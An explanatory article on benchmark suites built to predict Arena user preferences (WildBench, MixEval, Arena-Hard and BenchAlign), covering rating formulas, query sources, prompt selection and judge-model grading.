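# Benchmark suites built to track real user preferences: WildBench, MixEval, Arena-Hard and their successors

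## What these benchmark suites are and what they try to predict

A benchmark for language models is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks measure a skill such as arithmetic, programming or recall of facts. WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard, three suites from 2024, instead produce scores meant to predict how users would rank the same models in a blind comparison, where the user does not know which model wrote which answer.

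These suites are meant to predict the results of comparisons on Arena, a public website. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. By spring 2025 the site had collected over three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper critical of the resulting ranking.

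### The cost of asking people

A developer who has just finished training a model wants to know right away where it would land in the Arena ranking. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) estimated that using human votes to evaluate one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125, costs about $2,936. They multiplied the number of votes the model had received on Arena by $0.05, a rate from the crowdsourcing marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and added the cost of generating the answers. By the same method, they estimated $2.30 for MixEval and $0.60 for its harder subset. The suites that use a language model as grader cost more, at $25.30 for Arena-Hard and $88.90 for WildBench.

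Nobody pays the $2,936, because Arena's visitors vote in exchange for free use of the models. The sum also corresponds to nearly 59,000 votes, far more than most models had. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of about 8,000 votes per model in January 2024, which would cost $400 at the same rate. The estimates for the automatic suites are rough too. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave $5 and ten minutes for its cheaper scoring method and three to four times that cost for the other, both well below the $88.90.

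Even on the least favorable of these numbers, automatic benchmarks allow comparisons that voting does not. At ten minutes a run, a developer can test twenty candidate versions of a model on the same questions in under four hours, without showing any of them to outsiders. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the LMSYS post that introduced Arena-Hard, describes developers using benchmarks in this way to choose between models. A benchmark used this way is a cheap forecast of a slower and more expensive evaluation. A good forecast should assign high confidence when models are clearly unequal and low confidence when they are nearly equal.

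### From a vote to a rating

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side. A visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the first answer, the second answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because each visitor can say which of two answers they prefer, even though thousands of strangers cannot share one grading standard.

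A statistical model called Bradley-Terry turns these votes into a rating for each model. It gives every language model one number and assumes that the difference between two numbers fixes the chance of a win. On Arena's scale, with ratings Ra and Rb, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so their absolute level is a convention. Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings. The ratings are still called "Elo" because in its first months the site used the chess system of that name, which adjusts ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. Arena dropped that procedure in late 2023. A fixed version of a language model does not improve or decline as a chess player does,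 so the order of the votes had no reason to matter, and the new ratings were much more stable.

Lin and colleagues list May 2024 ratings for hard English prompts of 1293 for GPT-4o and 1251 for GPT-4-Turbo, a gap of 42 points. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−42/400)), or about 0.56, so GPT-4o should win about 56% of decided votes against GPT-4-Turbo. A 100-point gap would mean 64%, and a 400-point gap 91%.

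When Arena adopted the method, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the predicted share of decided votes slightly toward one half. The rating also does not measure whether either answer was good. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that among 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanging models from May 2023 to August 2024, an average of 17.1% were for "both are bad".

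The gaps at the top have since become very small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings, listed the first model at 1527 and the second at 1520 in the week to November 22, 2026. With a seven-point lead, the first model would be expected to win 51% of decided votes against the second. Places seven to ten were within two points of each other, and a model in joint 18th place, at 1490, would still win about 45% of decided votes against the leader. The margins of error shrink only slowly as votes accumulate. In September the site listed the leading model at 1507, plus or minus 5 points, after 27,189 votes, and the runner-up at 1505, plus or minus 4, after 72,099. Arena now publishes the best and worst rank that these margins allow for each model. A suite that reproduced the exact order of the top ten would therefore be partly reproducing noise. The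 realistic target is to match the broad order and show which models are too close to rank.

### Comparing two rankings

To show that a suite predicts the arena order, its builders usually report a rank correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (identical order). The two common versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. For n models without ties, Spearman's rho equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

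Ni and colleagues list the top five models on MixEval-Hard, the harder subset of MixEval, in this order: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Yi-Large. By their arena ratings of late May 2024, the order was GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Yi-Large. Opus and Gemini are each two places away from their arena rank, so Σd² is 8 and rho is 0.6. Three of the ten pairs disagree, so tau is 0.4. Over the whole range of models, however, the same suite's rho is 0.96, because the full list contains many pairs that are far apart and easy to order. The three models in the middle of the top five had arena ratings within ten points of each other. A high correlation over a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that a suite will correctly order the two models a developer is choosing between.

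### Questions with and without a right answer

A ground-truth question has a known correct answer, so it can be graded without opinion. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 topics, consists of such questions. They are easy to grade, and the results are easy to reproduce. But few real requests to chatbots resemble exam questions. One request in WildBench asks for an essay on the G20 summit and the world economy, longer than 1,200 words, "beautiful and poetic", full of data, and with references to ancient Indian history. This query is open-ended, meaning that many different essays would satisfy it and there is no answer key. In its launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS explained that it asks people to judge such answers because it is very hard to write a program that grades them.

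A judge model is a language model that takes the place of human voters. It receives a query, one or two answers, and instructions on what to look for, and returns either a grade or a verdict on which answer is better. As early evidence for this approach, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* reports that GPT-4 agreed with expert voters on answers by six models over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small early model, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge, and agreement on closely matched models is a harder test.

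### The predecessors of 2023

Two suites were already using judge models in 2023. MT-Bench has 80 hand-written tasks, each with a follow-up question, and the judge scores every answer. AlpacaEval has 805 tasks. Its judge compares each answer with one from a fixed model, and the tested model's score is how often it wins.

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval had different weaknesses. MT-Bench was too small and too coarse. LMSYS measured its separability, the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than the benchmark's sampling noise, on 20 leading models of April 2024. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, while a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length separated 83.2%, so AlpacaEval's main problem was its questions. Lin and colleagues found that it included questions as simple as "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes, with only 6% of its tasks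 on programming and 3% on mathematics. Its queries averaged 165 characters, against 979 in WildBench. These criticisms come from the builders of rival suites, who had an interest in making them, but the counts are easy to check.

Neither suite drew its tasks from a record of what people ask chatbots. The 2024 suites were designed to fill this gap, and they used two approaches. A third approach followed in 2026.

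### Three routes to the same prediction

The most direct approach is to use real queries and replace the human voters with a judge model. Lin and colleagues picked WildBench's 1,024 tasks from a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. LMSYS picked the 500 prompts in the first Arena-Hard from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Arena.

MixEval grades answers against known correct ones instead of having a judge rate their quality. Ni and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for questions people had written, then matched each one with the most similar question in a pool of existing ground-truth tests. The mix of subjects in the resulting exam follows what people ask about.

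*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) also starts from existing test questions but does not select them by topic. Its method, BenchAlign, takes a group of models whose order of preference is already known and learns a weight for each question so that the weighted scores reproduce that order. It then uses the weights to rank new models. The preferences in the experiments came from reward models, which are trained to score answers as a human rater might, rather than from arena votes, so the evidence for this method is one step further removed from real users.

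| Route | Suites | Source of the questions | How an answer earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select real queries and use a judge | WildBench, Arena-Hard | Chatbot logs; prompts from Arena | A judge model grades it or compares it with another model's answer |
| Match public questions to real queries | MixEval | Existing tests, chosen by similarity to questions from the web | It agrees with the known answer |
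| Learn question weights from preferences | BenchAlign | Existing tests, all kept at first | It meets the test's own scoring rule, times a learned weight |

WildBench and Arena-Hard rely on the judge model's preferences roughly matching those of human voters. MixEval and BenchAlign instead rely on the models that do best on questions with checkable answers also being the ones whose essays, advice and code people prefer. That isn't guaranteed, because a model can answer such questions correctly and still explain things badly.

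Whichever route its builders take, a suite comes out of much the same sequence of work:

1. Collect queries that real users wrote and decide which are worth keeping.
2. If the suite reuses public test questions, match them to those queries or learn a weight for each.
3. Grade the answers, against a known answer or with a judge model.
4. Turn the grades into one score per model. For suites with a judge this often means choosing a baseline model, the fixed model whose answers serve as the point of comparison, and deciding what to do about long or heavily formatted answers.
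5. Check the resulting order against human votes, which first requires knowing what those votes measure.
6. Renew the questions as models outgrow them or as copies turn up in training data.

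## Collecting real user queries and selecting the useful ones

The companies behind the most popular chatbots hold the largest collections of user queries but seldom publish them. Builders of preference-tracking suites have had four public sources, each of which reflects the people who supplied it: the WildChat logs, prompts that visitors typed into Arena, conversations from ShareGPT, and questions that people posted on web pages.

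### Who wrote the queries

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the million conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT's models. From April 2023 to May 2024, they ran two chatbots, one with GPT-3.5-Turbo and one with GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that their conversations could be made public. About 22% of the users' IP addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

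Zhao and colleagues report that, in a sample of 1,000 conversations, a classifier put 61.9% of the opening English prompts under writing help or creative writing and only 6.7% under coding. This runs against their warning that coding questions may be overrepresented, since they suspect from where the chatbots ran that most users had ties to the IT world. Some of the writing requests are rather specialized. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, reports a distinct cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Anonymity probably also attracted requests that people would not make under their own names. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3% in a sample from Arena's site.

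The best-documented arena prompts are in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from the site's first months, April to August 2023. It includes ordinary chats with a single model as well as blind comparisons. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) write in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They grouped the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, and coding and software was the dominant subject, with five topics. Two other topics contained many prompts built on the same template, which someone had probably submitted in bulk with a script. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people test and compare models. An arena visitor may therefore type a question mainly to see which model answers it well, while a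 WildChat user more often needs the answer.

ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to publish through a website of that name. It is small and almost entirely English, and people presumably shared the exchanges that went well or made them laugh. Zhao and colleagues compared the three logs, counting length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
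|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 94,145 |
| Users, estimated from IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 | not known |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Average tokens per user message | 296 | 70 | 94 |
| English share of turns | 53% | 78% | 92% |

For MixEval, Ni and colleagues instead used questions from public web pages and compared them with the other sources. They sampled up to 1,000 queries from each source, placed them on a two-dimensional map that puts similar topics close together, and had GPT-4 summarize the topics in each region. Prompts from Arena's site lay further toward programming and mathematics than the web questions or ShareGPT did, and the prompts in Arena-Hard lay further still. ShareGPT was the log most similar to the web questions.

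Ni and colleagues explain this pattern by the number of people behind each source: 5.4 billion internet users for the web, 100 million ChatGPT users for ShareGPT, and between 0.13 and 0.21 million people for each of the other logs. This explanation is weak because ShareGPT's 94,145 conversations come from the few ChatGPT users who published theirs, and the web questions come from people who ask things in public. The technical lean of the arena prompts is better supported, since Zheng and colleagues also found it with a different method.

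The lean toward technical prompts is appropriate in a suite meant to predict Arena ratings, because the people who write those prompts also cast the votes. But it gives a developer whose product serves the general public a distorted forecast of what users prefer.

### From a million conversations to WildBench's 1,024 tasks

Lin and colleagues started from WildChat and narrowed it down in eight steps:

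1. They removed queries shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000.
2. They removed conversations of more than five turns, because long conversations tend to wander across several topics.
3. They kept only English and removed toxic conversations.
4. They removed near-duplicates, meaning queries with a similarity above 0.9 to another query.
5. They kept only the last conversation from each device.
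6. They had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rate each task's difficulty on a five-point scale, and removed the tasks that all three rated "easy" or "very easy".
7. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, in such a way that the mix of task categories stayed close to WildChat's.
8. Human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks, with the help of a one-line summary of each query's intent by GPT-4-Turbo. This left 1,024.

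The similarity in step 4 is the cosine similarity between query embeddings. An embedding model turns each query into a vector, or long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Lin and colleagues chose 0.9 after looking at examples by hand.

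*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English transcripts in the public WildChat release, so the language rule alone discards 54% of the conversations. The log holds about five conversations per IP address. If addresses correspond roughly to devices, the rule in step 5 discards about four in five. That rule keeps one user with hundreds of Midjourney requests from filling the suite, but it doesn't filter out a text that many people paste in. Zhao and colleagues found one well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules, 2,337 times in messages from 531 users. The toxicity filter may catch that text, and the similarity rule is the safeguard against harmless templates that circulate in the same way.

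The difficulty filter in step 6 is lenient: it keeps a task if even one model rates it as medium, so it removes easy tasks but does not select the hardest ones. The last step removes nearly a third of the sample, leaving 1,024 tasks. Because 1,024 is a power of two, it was probably a target size rather than a sign of strict filtering.

WildBench also keeps any earlier turns of a conversation. In one task, a user asked for a spreadsheet formula that finds the last matching value in another sheet. The formula did not work, the chatbot repeated it, and the user now asks for an alternative. Nobody could answer or grade this request without the history. Including the history, WildBench prompts average 3,402 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard. Lin and colleagues also arranged for the WildChat team to withhold the chosen conversations from the public release so that developers would not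 train on them.

### How BenchBuilder picks prompts for Arena-Hard

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena-Hard was built with BenchBuilder, a procedure designed to be rerun on new data without human reviewers. The team began with 200,000 arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and everything not in English. A clustering algorithm then used embeddings to sort the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics, and a language model named each topic.

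Next, GPT-4-Turbo checked every prompt for seven qualities:

- specificity: the prompt asks for a well-defined output
- domain knowledge: answering takes knowledge of a particular field
- complexity: the task has several parts or levels
- problem-solving: the model has to analyze a problem and work out a solution
- creativity: the task calls for a creative approach
- technical accuracy: the answer has to be precise and correct
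- real-world application: the task relates to a practical use

A prompt's score is the number of qualities it has. "Yo, what up my brother" scores zero. A question about who was US president in 1975 scores four, for specificity, domain knowledge, technical accuracy and real-world application. A physics problem about an accelerating airplane scores six because it lacks only creativity, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each video frame scores seven.

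Li and colleagues discarded all prompts that scored below 6 and all topics with an average score below 5. More than 500 topics remained. They chose 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each to make the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. Taking the same number from each topic keeps the most popular topics from crowding out the others, but it also means that a topic's weight in the suite does not depend on how often people ask about it.

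Scoring 200,000 prompts that average 250 tokens each costs only $500 at $10 per million tokens (250 × 200,000 × $10 / 1,000,000). With the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at $0.90 per million tokens, it costs $45.

To check GPT-4-Turbo as an annotator, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 200 prompts. They treated the majority vote as the correct label, and GPT-4-Turbo matched it 85.6% of the time. Because this compares models only with other models, it would not reveal a mistake all four share, such as confusing jargon with difficulty. Errors also accumulate, because a prompt's score is the sum of seven labels. If 85.6% is the rate for a single quality and the errors are independent, GPT-4-Turbo gets all seven right for only about a third of prompts (0.856^7 ≈ 0.34). Many prompts near the cut-off of 6 will then land on the wrong side of it. The cut-off for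 whole topics is more reliable, since averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

### Testing whether selection helps

Li and colleagues also ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 queries from WildChat. They took two prompts from each of the 125 topics with the best scores and called the resulting 250-prompt suite Wild-Hard-Auto. They then compared it with 250 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for both. In a similar test, they compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 arena prompts.

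The main measure is confidence agreement, which is a score averaged over all pairs of models. A pair scores 1 if the suite and the arena both separate the two models with confidence and rank the same one higher. It scores −1 if both separate them with confidence but in opposite orders, and 0 if either does not separate them with confidence.

| Prompts | Confidence agreement with the arena | Separability | Spearman correlation |
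|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 250 selected | 88.6% | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| WildChat, 250 random | 36.4% | 75.6% | 45.5% |
| Arena, 500 selected | 84.2% | 80.5% | 94.7% |
| Arena, 500 random (first sample) | 57.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Arena, 500 random (second sample) | 66.1% | 76.3% | 72.5% |

Agreement cannot exceed separability under a literal reading of the definition, but it does in both rows of selected prompts. Li and colleagues probably averaged over only the pairs that the arena can separate. This does not affect the comparison between selected and random prompts, where the difference is very large.

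The separability column shows that the random WildChat prompts separated 75.6% of the model pairs, only 11 points fewer than the selected prompts. Their agreement with the arena was 52 points lower, so noise was not their main problem. For many pairs, they produced a confident ranking that was the reverse of the arena's. One possible reason is that answers to easy prompts differ little in quality, so the judge relies on length or tone. Another is that WildChat's many writing requests favor different models than the arena's technical questions do. The random arena prompts did better, as expected, since they came from the same people whose votes set the ranking, but there were also twice as many of them.

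The tests compare the whole selection procedure only with random draws from WildChat. Those draws can include greetings, duplicates and prompts in other languages, so ordinary cleaning may account for some of the gain, and how much the seven qualities add is unknown. The selection doesn't seem to need an expensive annotator. On a smaller set of ten models, prompts selected by Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 86.0% agreement, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4-Turbo's selection and 55.8% and 58.1% for two random samples.

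### Why harder prompts separate models better

When two models both correctly name the president in 1975, a voter or judge can only call a tie or choose by taste. On a harder prompt, the weaker model is more likely to make a mistake that decides the comparison.

The earliest evidence comes from human votes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo score arena prompts from 1 to 10 for their potential to test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They then compared how people had voted on 50 prompts scoring above 8 and 50 scoring below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of the high-scoring prompts but only 22% of the low-scoring ones. The samples are small, but the 30-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues later found the same trend for three other pairs of models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, so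 the human votes remain the stronger evidence.

In a simple calculation, selecting hard prompts cuts the number needed to tell two models apart by a factor of about 30. Suppose the better model wins 70% of comparisons on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones. If a share h of the prompts is hard, the better model's expected win rate is 0.5 + 0.2h, and telling that rate apart from 0.5 with 95% confidence takes about (0.98 / (0.2h))² prompts. That comes to 24 prompts if all of them are hard and about 740 if only 18% are. The 18% is realistic. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo label a sample of 75,000 arena prompts, and 17.9% had six or more of the seven qualities.

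Harder prompts are more useful only up to a point, however. A prompt that both models fail is as uninformative as one that both answer easily, so the right difficulty depends on the models being compared.

### Difficulty against representativeness

Selecting for difficulty changes which subjects a suite covers. A prompt needs six of the seven qualities to enter Arena-Hard. This usually excludes requests for a wedding poem or for advice after a quarrel, however hard they are to do well, because they need no technical accuracy and rarely involve systematic problem-solving. Coding requests have most of the qualities almost by definition. Li and colleagues concede that their seven qualities may favor technical subjects. By Lin and colleagues' count, coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard.

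WildBench sets a lower bar for difficulty and samples by category, so its tasks are somewhat easier but closer to the original mix of queries. How close is hard to check because the two papers use different categories. Lin and colleagues sort tasks into twelve, including editing, brainstorming, role playing and creative writing, whereas the WildChat paper groups writing help and creative writing together.

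The mix of tasks can decide which of two models scores higher. WildBench's leaderboard of September 2024 gives separate scores for five groups of tasks. On coding, Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku scored 37.0 and Cohere's Command R+ scored 28.4. Command R+ led 52.6 to 42.9 on creative tasks and also led on information seeking. If coding counts for 57% of the total and the other four groups share the rest equally, Haiku wins 38.4 to 34.2, but if coding counts for 4%, Command R+ wins 41.3 to 40.1. The second margin is small enough to be noise, but changing the task mix alone shifted the gap between the models by more than five points.

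This sensitivity also affects suites without a judge. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) reweighted the questions in four established tests, giving more or less weight to questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. This changed scores by up to 10% and moved models by up to 5 places out of 14.

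A skewed suite can still predict arena ratings well, because the arena's prompts have a similar skew and models that are good at coding tend to be good at other things. Arena-Hard matches the arena's ranking for hard English prompts (Spearman correlation 96.7%) somewhat better than the arena's general English ranking (93.2%). Readers could be misled if they take either number as a forecast for users with other needs.

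### The suites' task mix and actual use

There was little public data on what the general public asks chatbots when the 2024 suites appeared, but there is more now. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the paper, gives shares of 28.3% for guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for information seeking, from a sample of 1.58 million messages. Programming makes up only 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Coding therefore has more than thirteen times as much weight in Arena-Hard as in ChatGPT use.

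The study covers only consumer use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Use of Claude looks very different in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use that model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was still the most common use in February 2026, at 35% of a sample of a million conversations. The sample combines the Claude.ai website with the API, the interface through which other programs call the model. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the ChatGPT study counts messages rather than conversations, but the difference between 4% and 35% is too large for the counting method to explain. A suite that is roughly representative of one company's users can therefore be far off for another's.

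The mix of tasks is also changing. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes an adoption curve in which early users favor a few valuable tasks such as coding and later users bring a much wider range. An earlier Anthropic report found a similar pattern between countries, with more coding where adoption is low. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, the share of computer and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai since August 2025 and risen by 14% in the API, while personal use of the website has grown from 35% to 42%. Arena's visitors in 2023 were early adopters, so their prompts probably overstate how much coding people now do in a chat window.

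### Queries that never reach a suite

WildBench and Arena-Hard include only English queries, so a model's poor performance in Russian, for example, doesn't lower its score on either. This restriction excludes WildChat's Chinese and Russian data, which together make up a quarter of all turns in that dataset.

Arena-Hard also excludes every conversation with more than one turn, and WildBench excludes those with more than five. Li and colleagues attribute Arena-Hard's limit to a shortage of multi-turn conversations in public data, but 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. Many of these follow-ups occur because people do not say clearly what they want. One WildChat user asked only for "a ceer model paragraph". Zhao and colleagues note that vague requests like this often take more than one exchange to resolve. BenchBuilder favors specific prompts, so it tends to filter out vague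 ones. As a result, a model gets little credit for working out what a confused user means or for asking a sensible question back.

Recent queries are missing too. WildChat has continued to grow, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses in the later data, and much of this traffic is not real conversation. The study therefore uses only conversations from before September 2024. Anyone building a suite from newer WildChat logs has to filter out the traffic that isn't real conversation first.

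The largest gap in 2026 is agent tasks, in which a user gives one instruction and the model works through many steps, using files and tools. Coding has been moving to the API, which The Decoder attributes partly to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) now counts sessions with Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, alongside ordinary chats. The logs behind WildBench and Arena-Hard date from a time when people pasted code into a chat window and copied the answer back out. Their coding tasks, such as the program that counts faces in a video, can be answered in a single reply. Arena-Hard therefore does not test how programmers increasingly use these models, even though it gives most of its weight to coding.

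## Matching public test questions to real queries

WildBench and Arena-Hard test models on real user queries. MixEval instead uses such queries to select similar questions from existing tests, so its questions have known answers but only resemble what users asked.

### Finding two million queries on the web

The queries come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Most text on the web is not a question or request, so Ni and colleagues needed a detector that could pick out the passages that are. Simply instructing open models to do this worked poorly, and they built the detector in stages:

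1. They wrote a careful prompt for Vicuna 33B, an open model from 2023. With it, the model found over 99% of the queries in their test sets.
2. They ran the model on part of Common Crawl and collected about 20,000 likely queries.
3. GPT-4 labeled each of these as a query or not, more accurately than Vicuna could.
4. They trained Vicuna on GPT-4's labels. The retrained model had a recall above 99% and a precision above 98%.
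5. They ran the retrained model on Common Crawl and found 2 million queries.
6. GPT-4 Turbo filtered these again and sorted them by type of input and output. MixEval uses only those that ask for text and need nothing but text to answer.

Recall is the share of real queries that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are real queries. The precision is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on how common queries are in the test set. If half of the test items were queries, the detector would wrongly accept about 2% of the other texts. At that error rate, if only one web passage in a hundred is a query, only about a third of the finds are real queries. The second filter, GPT-4 Turbo, may therefore have had to remove many false finds.

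Ni and colleagues keep the 2 million queries private because some contain toxic or sensitive material and because developers could use them to predict future versions of the suite. But outsiders therefore cannot check how closely a test question matches the query it replaces.

### Replacing a query with a test question

The test questions come from a pool of 18 public benchmarks. Twelve are general, including MMLU, the quiz collection TriviaQA, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google. The other six cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), programming (MBPP and HumanEval), everyday physics (PIQA) and social situations (SIQA).

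For each sampled query q, the procedure picks the most similar question b in the pool B:

f(q) = argmax S(q, b), over all b in B that meet the length limit

S is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the query and the question, and "argmax" means the question with the highest S. The length limit applies to any text that comes with a question, such as a passage to read. The longest such text in MixEval has 954 tokens.

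In an invented example, someone asks on a web forum "how many people died on the titanic", and the limit is 1,000 tokens. The pool offers three candidates:

| Question in the pool | Similarity | Text to read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people died when the Titanic sank? | 0.93 | 1,200 tokens | Too long |
| In which year did the Titanic sink? | 0.78 | None | Chosen |
| Why does a steel ship float? | 0.34 | None | Less similar |

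The chosen question covers the same subject but tests a different fact. This does little harm if models that answer one question about a subject correctly tend to get others right. Requests without a close counterpart in the pool are a bigger problem. The formula sets no minimum similarity, so a request for a wedding speech still gets a match, perhaps a multiple-choice question about what guests do at weddings.

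### The resulting test

MixEval has 4,000 questions, about 95% of them in English. They average 23 tokens, far fewer than the average message in WildChat or on Arena's site. Just over half of the questions come from TriviaQA (31.2%) and MMLU (21.4%). The next largest sources are DROP (12.4%), which asks for counting or arithmetic based on a passage; HellaSwag (7.4%), which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text; and CommonsenseQA (5.3%). The two programming benchmarks have the smallest shares.

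These shares depend on the size of each benchmark as well as on what people ask. A benchmark with more questions has more chances to contain the closest match, and Ni and colleagues found that larger benchmarks generally got larger shares. Doubling the number of quiz questions in the pool would probably increase TriviaQA's share, even if people asked the same things as before. Subject matter also had an effect. Six benchmarks with a narrow range of questions, including HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH, got smaller shares of MixEval than they had of the pool.

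### Why a model still has to read the answers

Chat models don't reliably answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, which makes their replies harder to mark. One writes only "B". Another says that neither option is quite right, discusses trees as habitats for animals, and then settles on B. A third answers "B" and then makes up a new question with four options. A program that uses fixed rules to find the answer will misread some of these replies. Ni and colleagues found that marking by fixed rules gave unstable scores, especially on free-form questions, which have no options to choose from.

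MixEval uses GPT-3.5-Turbo, a small and cheap model, to read the tested model's answers. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo only identifies which option the tested model chose. On free-form questions, it compares the answer with the known one and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In an example from its instructions, the known answer is 375,000 tokens of a cryptocurrency, a model answers "3/8 million", and the correct score is 1.

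This is much easier than a judge model's job because GPT-3.5-Turbo is given the answer, but it still takes some judgment. In another example, the question is which car appears in the film *Christine*. The known answer is a 1958 Plymouth Fury, and the instructions give half credit for "Christine", the car's name in the film, though another grader might reasonably give none.

The known answers can also be poor. A third example is a question about where Edgar Lungu became prime minister in 2015, although he became president of Zambia that year. The accepted answers include "Zambian cuisine" and "Health care in Zambia".

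Models' scores barely changed between versions of MixEval with different questions, which Ni and colleagues cite as evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo reads answers reliably. This stability makes large random errors unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a consistent one, such as always misreading a particular model's style. MixEval's code also lets developers use an open model to read the answers, but scores may not be comparable when different models do the reading.

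### How MixEval-Hard selects difficult questions

In the spring of 2024, the best models already answered about 88% of MixEval's questions correctly. To separate them better, Ni and colleagues drew 1,000 harder questions from the 4,000 and called the result MixEval-Hard. They first gave each question i a difficulty score:

ξᵢ = Σⱼ μⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the accuracy of model j on all of MixEval, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if that model got question i wrong and 0 if it got it right. A mistake by a strong model therefore counts for more than a mistake by a weak one. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities of being drawn:

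pᵢ = e^(λξᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λξₖ)

The setting λ determines how strongly the draw favors difficult questions. At λ = 0, all questions are equally likely.

Take three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and let λ be 1:

| Models that miss the question | Difficulty score | Relative chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 |
| Only the weakest | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Only the strongest | 0.9 | 2.5 |
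| The two weaker ones | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 | 3.3 |
| All three | 2.1 | 8.2 |

A question that only the strongest model misses scores 0.9, while one that the two weaker models miss scores 1.2 and is about 1.35 times as likely to be drawn. With λ = 5, it would be 4.5 times as likely. The first question's lower score makes sense because a miss by only the best model is more likely to be a fluke than a sign that the question is hard.

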